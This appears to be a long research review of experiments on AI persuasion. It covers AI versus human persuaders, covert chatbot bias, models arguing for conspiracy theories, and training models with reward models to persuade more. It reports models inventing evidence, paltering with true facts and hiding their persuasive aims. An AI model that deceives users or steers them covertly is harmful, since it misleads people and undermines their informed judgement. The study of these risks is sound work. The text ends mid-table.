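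The contest favoured the AI in some respects. To keep AI-written text out of the human replies, the platform disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the reader had answered. A debater with prepared paragraphs to paste in would probably have done better. Canvassers also normally speak to people face to face. The finding that AI beats experts applies to live text conversation between strangers, which is a growing part of political campaigning but far from all of it.

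In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of these readers rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders'.

### Votes, petitions and donations

Attitudes to candidates in a national election should be harder to change than attitudes to policy proposals, which are a fairly easy target because many readers have never thought about them. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) had voters in three countries chat with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala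 Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Harris supporters moved a little over two points in the other direction, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Facts mattered here too, as PsyPost reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the models from using facts and evidence.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

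These outcomes are all ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

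The experiments also suggest why the models that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. A model can raise a sceptic's rating from 30 to 45 and still leave her unlikely to sign, or it can get a supporter to sign without changing her rating. The correlation between attitude change and signatures is imprecise because it rests on 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

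The last test in the experts study measured donations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Readers chatted with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model on a non-political subject, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers had told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, because this had worked well for petitions.

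The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per reader over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. When the researchers offered readers a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment, which is what charities want from a canvasser.

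### Eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot

In every one of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- The *stealth* group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
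- The *control* group used the same kind of chatbot without any such modification.
- The *overt* group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, measured as shares of people who changed their answer. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the two effects would be about 1 point and 11 points. The 11-point effect is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

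The overt group therefore confirms the survey studies on their own terms. It measures what a persuasive conversation does to someone who has one. The stealth group measures something else, namely the effect of using a biased chatbot for eight weeks, averaged over everyone who had access to it. Many of those people may have asked for recipes and help with spreadsheets and never mentioned the policy. Roughly,

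average effect = share of users who discuss the topic × effect on those who do

An average shift of 0.034 could mean that one user in ten discussed the policy and moved by 0.34, about as much as people in the overt group, or that everyone discussed it and hardly moved. In the first case, the main protection against a biased chatbot would be that people rarely discuss politics with it. The second would suggest that people resist arguments they didn't ask for, or that a passing remark is too brief to persuade them.

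Chance also matters when an effect is this small. If the three groups were equally large and the analysis ignored people's initial views, the typical chance error in the difference between two groups would be about 0.04 standard deviations. Using initial views would reduce that error. So the true stealth effect may be zero or two or three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

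Timing probably accounts for some of the gap. The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade if the survey followed soon after. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and in the experts study about 14% remained after five to ten months. If the effect of Kalla's overt conversation faded at the same rates, it would be roughly 0.14 standard deviations after a month and 0.05 after most of a year. By then it would be closer to the stealth chatbot's effect, although that would presumably also fade once people stopped using the chatbot.

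### Whether survey scores forecast influence

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Several researchers who accept the survey results agree that reaching people is the main obstacle. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted whether people would sit through long, fact-filled political discussions outside a paid survey.

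CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 tried out AI text messaging to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if every one of them had then had a conversation that moved them 10 points, the average effect across all the targeted voters would have been 0.17 points. Only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, though none of the experiments required a conversation nearly that long.

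Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence because the models get much of their advantage from conversation, which these advertisements don't involve. Polls also miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide an effect of half a point in either direction. His examples from foreign influence operations have a similar weakness. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. These scores show that hardly anyone saw the posts, but they are little evidence of how the posts affected the people who read them.

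AI persuasion may still be a worthwhile investment even if its reach is low. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message and then accept it. According to Simon, the paper's estimate, including the cost of reaching people, is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary. The estimate is also uncertain because it relies partly on guesses by 12 academics and campaign practitioners about how much of a survey effect would persist in the real world.

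One argument for taking the survey scores more seriously is that a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to find voters and get them to reply, as a campaign does. Hundreds of millions of people already use the chatbot every week, and some of them ask it political questions. For that company, the relevant figure is the effect on people who raise the topic themselves.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested persuasion in shopping, where the topic is certain to come up. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose a book from a real catalogue to keep after the study. When a chatbot actively promoted certain titles, 61.2% of people chose one of them, far more than when the same titles had a prominent place in search results or in the chat. Only 17.9% noticed the bias, and that fell to 9.5% when the researchers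 told the chatbot to hide its intentions. A book choice is easier to influence than a political opinion, since most people have no position to defend. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that covert persuasion by chatbots is generally weak.

There is also little sign that concealing a model's aim makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some readers learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and saw its exact instructions. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 policy issues tested. The researchers had picked issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere. In *Just the Facts*, a simple warning made no detectable difference to belief in conspiracy theories, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule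 out a reduction of several points in the persuasive effect. If readers are at least as easy to persuade when they don't know a model's aim, the stealth chatbot's small effect in Kalla's experiment most likely comes from how rarely or briefly it had the chance to argue.

One percentage point may also matter more than it sounds. In the campaign experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race had an effect of 0.8 points immediately after people watched it, and campaigns spend heavily on such advertisements. A shift of that size across all the users of a popular chatbot could decide a close election. But the true effect of Kalla's stealth chatbot might be zero, and the estimate comes from a single policy, so a company that wanted to influence an election couldn't rely on getting such a shift.

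The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because the overt conversation in Kalla's experiment was about as persuasive as the survey studies would predict. Survey scores seem to be a good guide to the short-run effect of a persuasive conversation on someone willing to have it, but they are poor at predicting how many people will have one. Estimating a model's influence on a population requires both. Two models with identical scores could differ a great deal in ordinary use if one was better at steering users towards the topic or keeping them talking, and a study that pays its readers to talk about an assigned issue can't detect that difference.

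## Argument quality and measured effect compared

An assessor who judges a text's arguments rather than their effect needs criteria she can apply before anyone has reacted to the text.

### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair, two philosophers in Canada, set out a widely used standard in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. They proposed that a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the fallacy that matches each criterion. "Every town with free buses has halved its traffic" is a problematic premise if nobody can back it up. "The mayor's brother-in-law is against free buses" is an irrelevant reason. "The number 9 bus was full last Saturday, so the whole town wants free buses" is a hasty conclusion, even if the bus was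 full.

After thirty years of criticism, Blair concluded in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria still have a place, though in much-modified roles. There is no rule for weighing them against each other, so two careful assessors may rank a pair of mediocre arguments differently.

Computer scientists wanted to measure argument quality numerically. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the existing theories, organised them into 15 dimensions and published 320 arguments scored on every dimension. One dimension is overall quality, and the other 14 form three groups.

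| Dimension | What an assessor judges | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Whether the premises support the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Effectiveness | Whether the argument would persuade its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency in the wider debate, including whether it discusses both sides |

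Cogency is the same standard as Johnson and Blair's. Effectiveness concerns a text's effect on an audience, so it belongs with the effect-defined objectives. But the annotators score it by reading the text, without testing it on anyone, so the score is a prediction of an effect, much like perceived persuasiveness.

*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a comparison, on 100 arguments, of overall quality ratings with ratings of individual dimensions such as cogency and effectiveness. The overall ratings correlated most strongly with effectiveness. A developer who trains a model on overall ratings to avoid rewarding persuasion may therefore still reward a good deal of it. It would be better to ask about cogency specifically, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) does by having language models compare pairs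 of arguments on each dimension separately.

### Strong by definition

Persuasion researchers had also been studying argument quality, but they usually meant something else by it. In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the *elaboration likelihood model*, which says that readers who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while readers who don't rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting an expert. To find strong and weak arguments for testing this, the researchers asked people to think carefully about a message and list their thoughts. They called the message strong if the thoughts were mostly favourable and weak if they were mostly unfavourable.

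In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995), O'Keefe objected that using a pretest to identify "strong" texts defines quality by its effect. The pretest almost guarantees that these texts will persuade careful readers more, and if they don't, researchers can blame the texts instead of the theory. O'Keefe had earlier compared such findings to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. He and Sally Jackson also reviewed the problem in 1995.

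According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), researchers still frequently label arguments "strong" or "weak" without independent criteria. Some of the "weak" arguments point to undesirable consequences, which makes them arguments for the other side. For example, if readers are told that free buses would bring more fights on board and don't become more supportive of free buses, this shows only that they dislike fights. Training can involve the same circular reasoning. A developer who rewards a model for attitude change needs to check the quality of its arguments in some other way before claiming that it has learned to write strong ones.

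O'Keefe thought that the "strong" messages were probably also better by independent standards, and *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) supports his view. Two judges assessed Petty and Cacioppo's 18 arguments for a compulsory final exam using a checklist of questions, such as whether some other explanation was plausible. Their answers were favourable about 90% of the time for the strong arguments and 71% for the weak ones.

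The same paper then tested whether readers notice this kind of difference. Sixty Dutch students read a case for a similar exam. Every version described the same benefits, but half the students read one in which the researchers had weakened the support. One flawed version credited the exam with a 34% rise in grades, then mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. The flawed texts persuaded readers as well as the sound ones did. This is only weak evidence that the flaws made no difference to attitudes, because with 30 readers per group the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The students' written thoughts are stronger evidence that they missed the flaws, since only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned one.

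Readers do notice whether they would like the promised outcome. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found that "quality" in Petty and Cacioppo's materials mixed up how desirable a consequence was with how strongly the text argued that it would follow. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two separately. Promising more desirable consequences made texts more persuasive, but giving better support for the predictions did not, even among readers whom the issue affected.

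Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) got a more encouraging result in *Arguing about desirable consequences*. They asked 235 people with no training in argumentation to rate 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. Some versions of the arguments broke the rules for good arguments of their type, and participants responded to most of these violations. They may have done better than people reading a whole text because judging one short argument after another leaves little to do except look for flaws. A conversation with a model that sends 300 words at a time is probably more like reading a whole text.

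### One text, two readers

A quality score depends on two things and an effect score on three:

quality = f(question, text)

effect = g(question, text, reader)

Suppose a text argues for free buses on the ground that more people would use them, and cites passenger counts published by the next town. Two readers find it equally believable. Before reading, each thinks a rise in passengers is 40% likely, and afterwards 80%. One of them drives to work and would like fewer cars in front of her. She would rate the scheme 60 if it filled the buses and 30 if it didn't. The other already travels free on a pensioner's pass and wants to keep his seat. He would rate it 35 if it filled the buses and 55 if it didn't. If each reader's rating is an average of these two figures, weighted by probability, hers rises from 42 to 54 and his falls from 47 to 39.

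| Reader | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 | +12 |
| Pensioner | 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 55 = 47 | 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 55 = 39 | −8 |

An assessor gives this text a single mark for argument quality. The premise has a source and bears on the question, but the text would need to deal with cost and crowding before it could justify the policy. The measured effect depends on who reads the text. If 70% of the readers are like the driver, the average change is +6 points, and if only 30% are, it is −2.

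A writer therefore has to work differently to score well on argument quality than on measured effect. She can check the passenger counts herself to make her argument good, but to make it effective she has to predict how the reader will react. Her argument will have more effect on the pensioner if she leaves the counts out.

A sceptic may reply that the assessor has a reader in mind too, since a premise has to be acceptable to somebody. The pensioner might say that fuller buses are no reason for the scheme. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls assessing arguments a prime example of a subjective task, on which people with different backgrounds and values are bound to disagree. Experts disagree as well. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that agreement among the three experts who scored the arguments in the 2017 collection ranged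 from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who in *The Social Epistemology of Argument* separates acceptance, what an audience believes, from acceptability, what it ought to believe given its situation. An assessor may still take the audience into account. A traffic engineer has evidence that a layperson lacks, so a premise can be acceptable to one and not to the other. But the assessor is considering the reader's reasons, not her reaction, and a reader can be wrong about her reasons. If she dismisses the passenger counts because she can't stand the council, the counts are still acceptable, but if the text lowers her rating by 8 points, its effect on her is −8 however poor her grounds.

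Disagreement between assessors is therefore different from a difference in how readers react. Two assessors who disagree about whether one year's figures are enough can discuss how much passenger numbers vary from year to year, and one may change her mark. When the text raises the driver's attitude rating and lowers the pensioner's, neither reader has made a mistake that anyone could correct. This argument for quality scores is weaker on questions of value than on questions of fact. An assessor can mark the text down for ignoring crowding, but no evidence will settle how much a seat on the bus matters.

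Govier also argues that when readers can't check a claim themselves, the trustworthiness of the person making it is relevant to whether they should accept it. This complicates the lesson of Hovland and Weiss's experiment with trusted and distrusted sources, because a student who believed *Pravda* less than Oppenheimer on atomic submarines may have been reasoning well. O'Keefe likewise defends relying on experts as sensible for people with limited time. So an effect that comes from the source isn't necessarily a defect if the expertise is real.

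### Whether good practice persuades better

The choice between scoring argument quality and scoring measured effect would matter little if better arguments reliably moved people more. O'Keefe looked for conflicts between the two in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), using his meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message. A positive correlation means the version with the listed feature was more persuasive.

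| What one version did and the other didn't | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| State the conclusion explicitly | 17 | .10 |
| State the conclusion in more detail | 18 | .10 |
| Name the sources of its information | 13 | .07 |
| Spell out the supporting argument | 18 | .14 |
| Answer opposing arguments | 42 | .08 |
| Mention opposing arguments without answering them | 65 | −.05 |

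Following good practice evidently doesn't make a text less persuasive, and usually makes it slightly more so. A correlation of .10 means that a randomly chosen reader of the better version ends up more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 56% of the time. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gain is around 6 points, which would be useful in a campaign. But the ratings from the two groups of readers overlap far too much for anyone to infer the quality of a text from its effect.

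These practices also mostly concern how openly a writer argues, and none of the comparisons tests whether the premises are true. In the studies that named their sources, most were respectable, but a fabricated source might have persuaded readers just as well. O'Keefe reports that better arguments gain more of an advantage when readers think harder, but this finding comes from the same research as the circular definition of quality.

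*Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) collects cases in which argument quality and measured effect diverge. Patients think better of an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the information is the same. There is also some evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who see more danger are less likely to smoke. A health campaign that corrected the overestimates would be more accurate but would probably deter fewer people from smoking.

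### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A more direct test is to have the same model argue for true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory, then asked for the rating again. The conversations typically took five to ten minutes. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the evidence nearly always supported the model that argued against the theory.

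The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version from which researchers had removed the safety training, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to be accurate. The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of early 2026. In every experiment except the third, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The experiments had no control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to a model about something else.

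| Model | Belief change, arguing for the theory | Belief change, arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

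When models were free to lie, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage in average belief change. The confidence interval from the first experiment rules out an advantage of more than about 1 point, and the one from the second allows up to 3.6. In the fourth experiment, Claude moved people further towards the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the reverse. Models that lied more were not obviously more persuasive. Among the three newer models in the table, Claude had the largest effect in favour of the theories and the smallest share of false claims, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

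Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale, and the second experiment gave a similar result. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the arguments against a theory contradicted the reader's own view. In an analysis that pools all four experiments, participants rated the model higher when it argued against the theories. This conflicts with the paper's own abstract, so the finding that readers favored arguments for the theories is best supported for GPT-4o. Whichever side readers rated higher, their ratings of an argument's strength don't measure its quality.

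Truth did have an advantage in some other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and another model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Few people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life could expect a correction that came straight away and dealt with their actual conversation.

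The largest difference was in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims that could embarrass them in public. These were stated intentions about posts that nobody published, but they show that the choice of outcome measure can change which side appears more persuasive.

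When told to argue for a theory, GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that experiment, complied in 21.4% of conversations, declined in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. It was the most accurate of the four models but would rank last by how far it moved readers towards the assigned stance.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

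In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect in favour of the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them barely changed.

The model lost persuasive effect in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues emphasise the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, but on these figures the two contributed about equally to the loss.

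The third experiment had different participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, and the researchers hadn't preregistered it. Neither seems likely to explain such a large drop, particularly as age had no reliable relationship with how much people's attitudes changed.

The model could still raise belief in false theories with mostly true statements, a practice known as *paltering*. A model arguing that aircraft spray the public with chemicals might truthfully mention that the US Army once released test particles over American cities. That premise is acceptable and somewhat relevant, but far from sufficient. Checking claims one at a time tests only for acceptability, so it misses this kind of argument. An assessor who also asks whether the premises justify the conclusion is more likely to catch it.

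### When both sides can score

These results support a general argument about effect-defined objectives. Take a factual question with one right answer, and suppose that a model moves readers by T points when it argues for that answer and by F points when it argues for a wrong one. If it argues each side half the time, then

average score = (T + F) ÷ 2

average movement towards the truth = (T − F) ÷ 2

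When T and F are equal, the movement towards the truth is zero, however high the score is, so a developer who sees only the score can't tell whether readers have become better informed. The results below come from applying the formulas to the GPT-4o experiments, with the side against the conspiracy theory standing in for the truth.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average score | Average movement towards the truth |
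|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| Standard | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Told to be accurate | 7.8 | 3.2 |

Choosing the version with the highest score would mean choosing the one that helped readers least. The accuracy instruction lowered the standard version's score by more than a third but produced nearly all of readers' movement towards the truth.

The argument has limits. T and F can differ, and where true positions persuade more, the score carries some information about which side is true. In the first experiment, a shift of 40 points or more was about twice as likely to come from a conversation against the theory, so someone who saw only the size of the shift could guess the side correctly about 70% of the time. An experimenter can also assign only true stances, so that every point scored is a move towards the truth, but she must already know which stances are true, and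 the score doesn't help her find out. On a question that depends partly on values, such as free buses, the argument applies only to the factual claims involved.

Both sides of a question can also score well on argument quality, since careful reasoning from incomplete evidence sometimes leads to a false conclusion. This is usually harder for the side that is wrong, because it tends not to have enough acceptable premises to support its conclusion. GPT-4o had this difficulty once it could no longer make things up.

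## Training on the measured reactions of people

To raise a model's score, a developer has to turn readers' ratings into something the model can learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in two ways, using the conversations from their first study, which ended on 12 January 2025. New readers began talking to the resulting models on 7 March. Ratings from single conversations are noisy, which is a problem for both methods.

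### Choosing conversations to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning needs good examples for the model to copy. Choosing the conversations with the largest attitude change would mostly select readers who were easy to persuade, such as those who started at 20 and had plenty of room to move up, or those who discussed an issue on which hardly anyone has a firm view.

The researchers therefore selected in two steps. They first dropped every conversation with six of the smaller models, which on average had moved readers less than GPT-4o's 200-word message did. For the remaining conversations, they fitted a linear model that predicted a reader's final rating from her first rating, the issue, her confidence in her view, how important she found the issue, and her background (age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI). The *residual* is what this prediction misses:

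residual = actual final rating − predicted final rating

Suppose one reader's support for free buses rises from 20 to 40, and the linear model predicted 38. Her residual is 2. Another reader's support rises from 70 to 85 when the model predicted 74, so his residual is 11. He moved less than she did, but much more than people like him usually do, so his conversation is more likely to be selected.

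The researchers kept the quarter of conversations with the largest positive residuals, 10,302 in all. They trained on 9,270 of these and set the rest aside for testing.

Using residuals removes whatever the linear model can predict about a reader, but not the other things that affect her rating. She may have been in an agreeable mood, misread the scale, or heard something about buses on the radio that morning. A rough calculation, with assumed figures rather than estimates from the study, illustrates how much this matters.

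Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 2% of their variance comes from the conversation itself. In a normal distribution, the top quarter lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. So

average residual of the selected conversations = 1.27 × 20 ≈ 25.4 points

part of it due to the conversation = 0.02 × 25.4 ≈ 0.5 points

The selected conversations score 25 points above average, but only about 0.5 points of that comes from the conversations themselves. The rest comes from having more agreeable readers, so a model that imitated these conversations perfectly would gain only about 0.5 points. The standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues report suggest a spread nearer 15 points than 20, which would reduce the gain to about 0.4. If the conversation accounted for 10% of the variance instead of 2%, the gain would be about 2.5 points at the 20-point spread,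 so the method could work in principle.

Filtering training data by average effects over many readers is safer than filtering it by individual readers' ratings. The researchers did this when they dropped the six weakest models, based on each model's average effect over hundreds of readers. They could also have selected conversations by persuasion strategy. The information strategy worked best on average, so keeping every conversation that used it, even the failures, would probably have given a better training set than picking individual successes.

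### Predicting how a conversation will end

The second method also learns from conversations that failed. For its reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the outcomes of the 56,283 conversations from the first study.

A reward model that helps to choose replies has to judge unfinished conversations. The researchers therefore cut each conversation off after every turn, so a six-turn conversation became six examples, the first containing only the first turn, the second containing the first two, and so on. Conversations averaged nearly seven turns, which makes about 380,000 examples. These contain less information than the same number of separately rated conversations would, because all the examples from one conversation share its final rating.

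For each example, the reward model learned to predict four things:

- the persuasive effect by the end of the conversation
- whether the reader gave the latest message a thumbs-up, which meant that she found it particularly compelling
- what the reader would write next
- how she would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy

The researchers used only the first prediction to choose replies. They added the other three to prevent *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of finding patterns that also hold for new ones. The thumbs-up and the next message may be especially useful for this because they are reactions to a single reply, whereas the final rating reflects the whole conversation.

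At each turn, the reward model then selected the reply it scored highest, out of 12 candidates in the second study and 20 in the third (best-of-k selection). This method doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so it works even with models that outsiders can't retrain, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

The drawback is the amount of computation it takes. A conversation with six replies requires 72 drafts at k = 12 and 120 at k = 20, and the reward model has to score every one.

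A developer could avoid this by training the writer to imitate the replies that the reward model picked. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try that, but they did use the reward model to choose between replies written by a model that was already fine-tuned.

### What happened with new readers

The second study compared four versions of each of two open Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion: the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the reward model. The study could test the commercial models only with and without the reward model.

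| Models | Effect without persuasion training | Change from fine-tuning | Change from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama models, k = 12 | 7.3 points | +0.26 | +2.32 |
| Commercial models, second study, k = 12 | 9.8 points (both studies) | not tested | −0.08 |
| Commercial models, third study, k = 20 | 9.8 points (both studies) | not tested | +0.80 |

The reward model made the open models about a third more persuasive. The effect of fine-tuning wasn't statistically significant (p = .23), with a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7. That range includes the half-point gain in the illustration, so the result is what one would expect if individual ratings are mostly noise. There was no sign that the two methods worked better or worse together than separately.

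The gain was clearest for the small Llama model. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored every reply, so the whole system was much larger than the model that wrote the text. A small reward model might work nearly as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

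A gain of 2.32 points is also about what the instruction to use information, which is only a few sentences long, achieved over the basic instruction. Newer models have since moved readers more without a reward model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, models from 2025 and 2026 with the information instruction moved readers by about 13 or 14 points. The issues and readers were different, so the comparison is loose, but someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot today would probably gain more by switching to a newer model than by adding a reward model to an old one.

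### Why the reward model did better than imitation

Both methods used ratings from the same study, but the reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it could learn what distinguished them from successful ones. A model that imitates only successes can't learn this difference. If most conversations open with a polite question, whether they go well or badly, it will learn to open with one too.

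The two methods also handle agreeable readers differently. Some readers would have changed their attitudes a lot whatever the model wrote, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy the replies they happened to receive. The reward model also predicts a high final rating for an agreeable reader, but her agreeableness raises the scores of all 12 candidate replies by about the same amount, so it hardly affects which one ranks highest.

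The larger Llama model may also have had little to learn from fine-tuning, because it was trained mostly to write like a model that was no more persuasive. GPT-4o produced about three-quarters of the conversations that survived the first filter, and in the first study it moved readers by 8.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the larger Llama model.

Both methods made conversations shorter, as the supplement by Hackenburg and colleagues records.

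| Version | Messages per reader, 8-billion model | Messages per reader, 405-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| With the reward model | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with the reward model | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The reward model therefore had a larger effect in fewer turns. Shorter conversations may have hidden some improvement in the fine-tuned versions, because seeing fewer replies could have offset the benefit of each reply being slightly better.

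Selection may have made some readers give up entirely, though the evidence for this is weaker. Among readers of the commercial models in the second study, 4.1% left before their final rating when the system used the reward model, compared with 2.8% when it didn't. In the third study, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Neither method rewarded replies for keeping readers talking, which wouldn't matter much in a paid survey but would in ordinary use.

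### How much selection can gain

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what best-of-k selection can achieve. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and let r be the correlation between the reward model's scores and those effects. A reply whose score is one standard deviation above average will then, on average, be r × s points more persuasive than a typical reply. Write m for the number of standard deviations by which the highest of k scores exceeds the average. The expected gain is

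gain ≈ r × s × m

If the scores follow a normal distribution and the candidates are independent, m is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. The table again uses assumed figures for illustration, with a correlation of 0.4 and two possible spreads.

| Candidates (k) | m | Gain if s = 3 points | Gain if s = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
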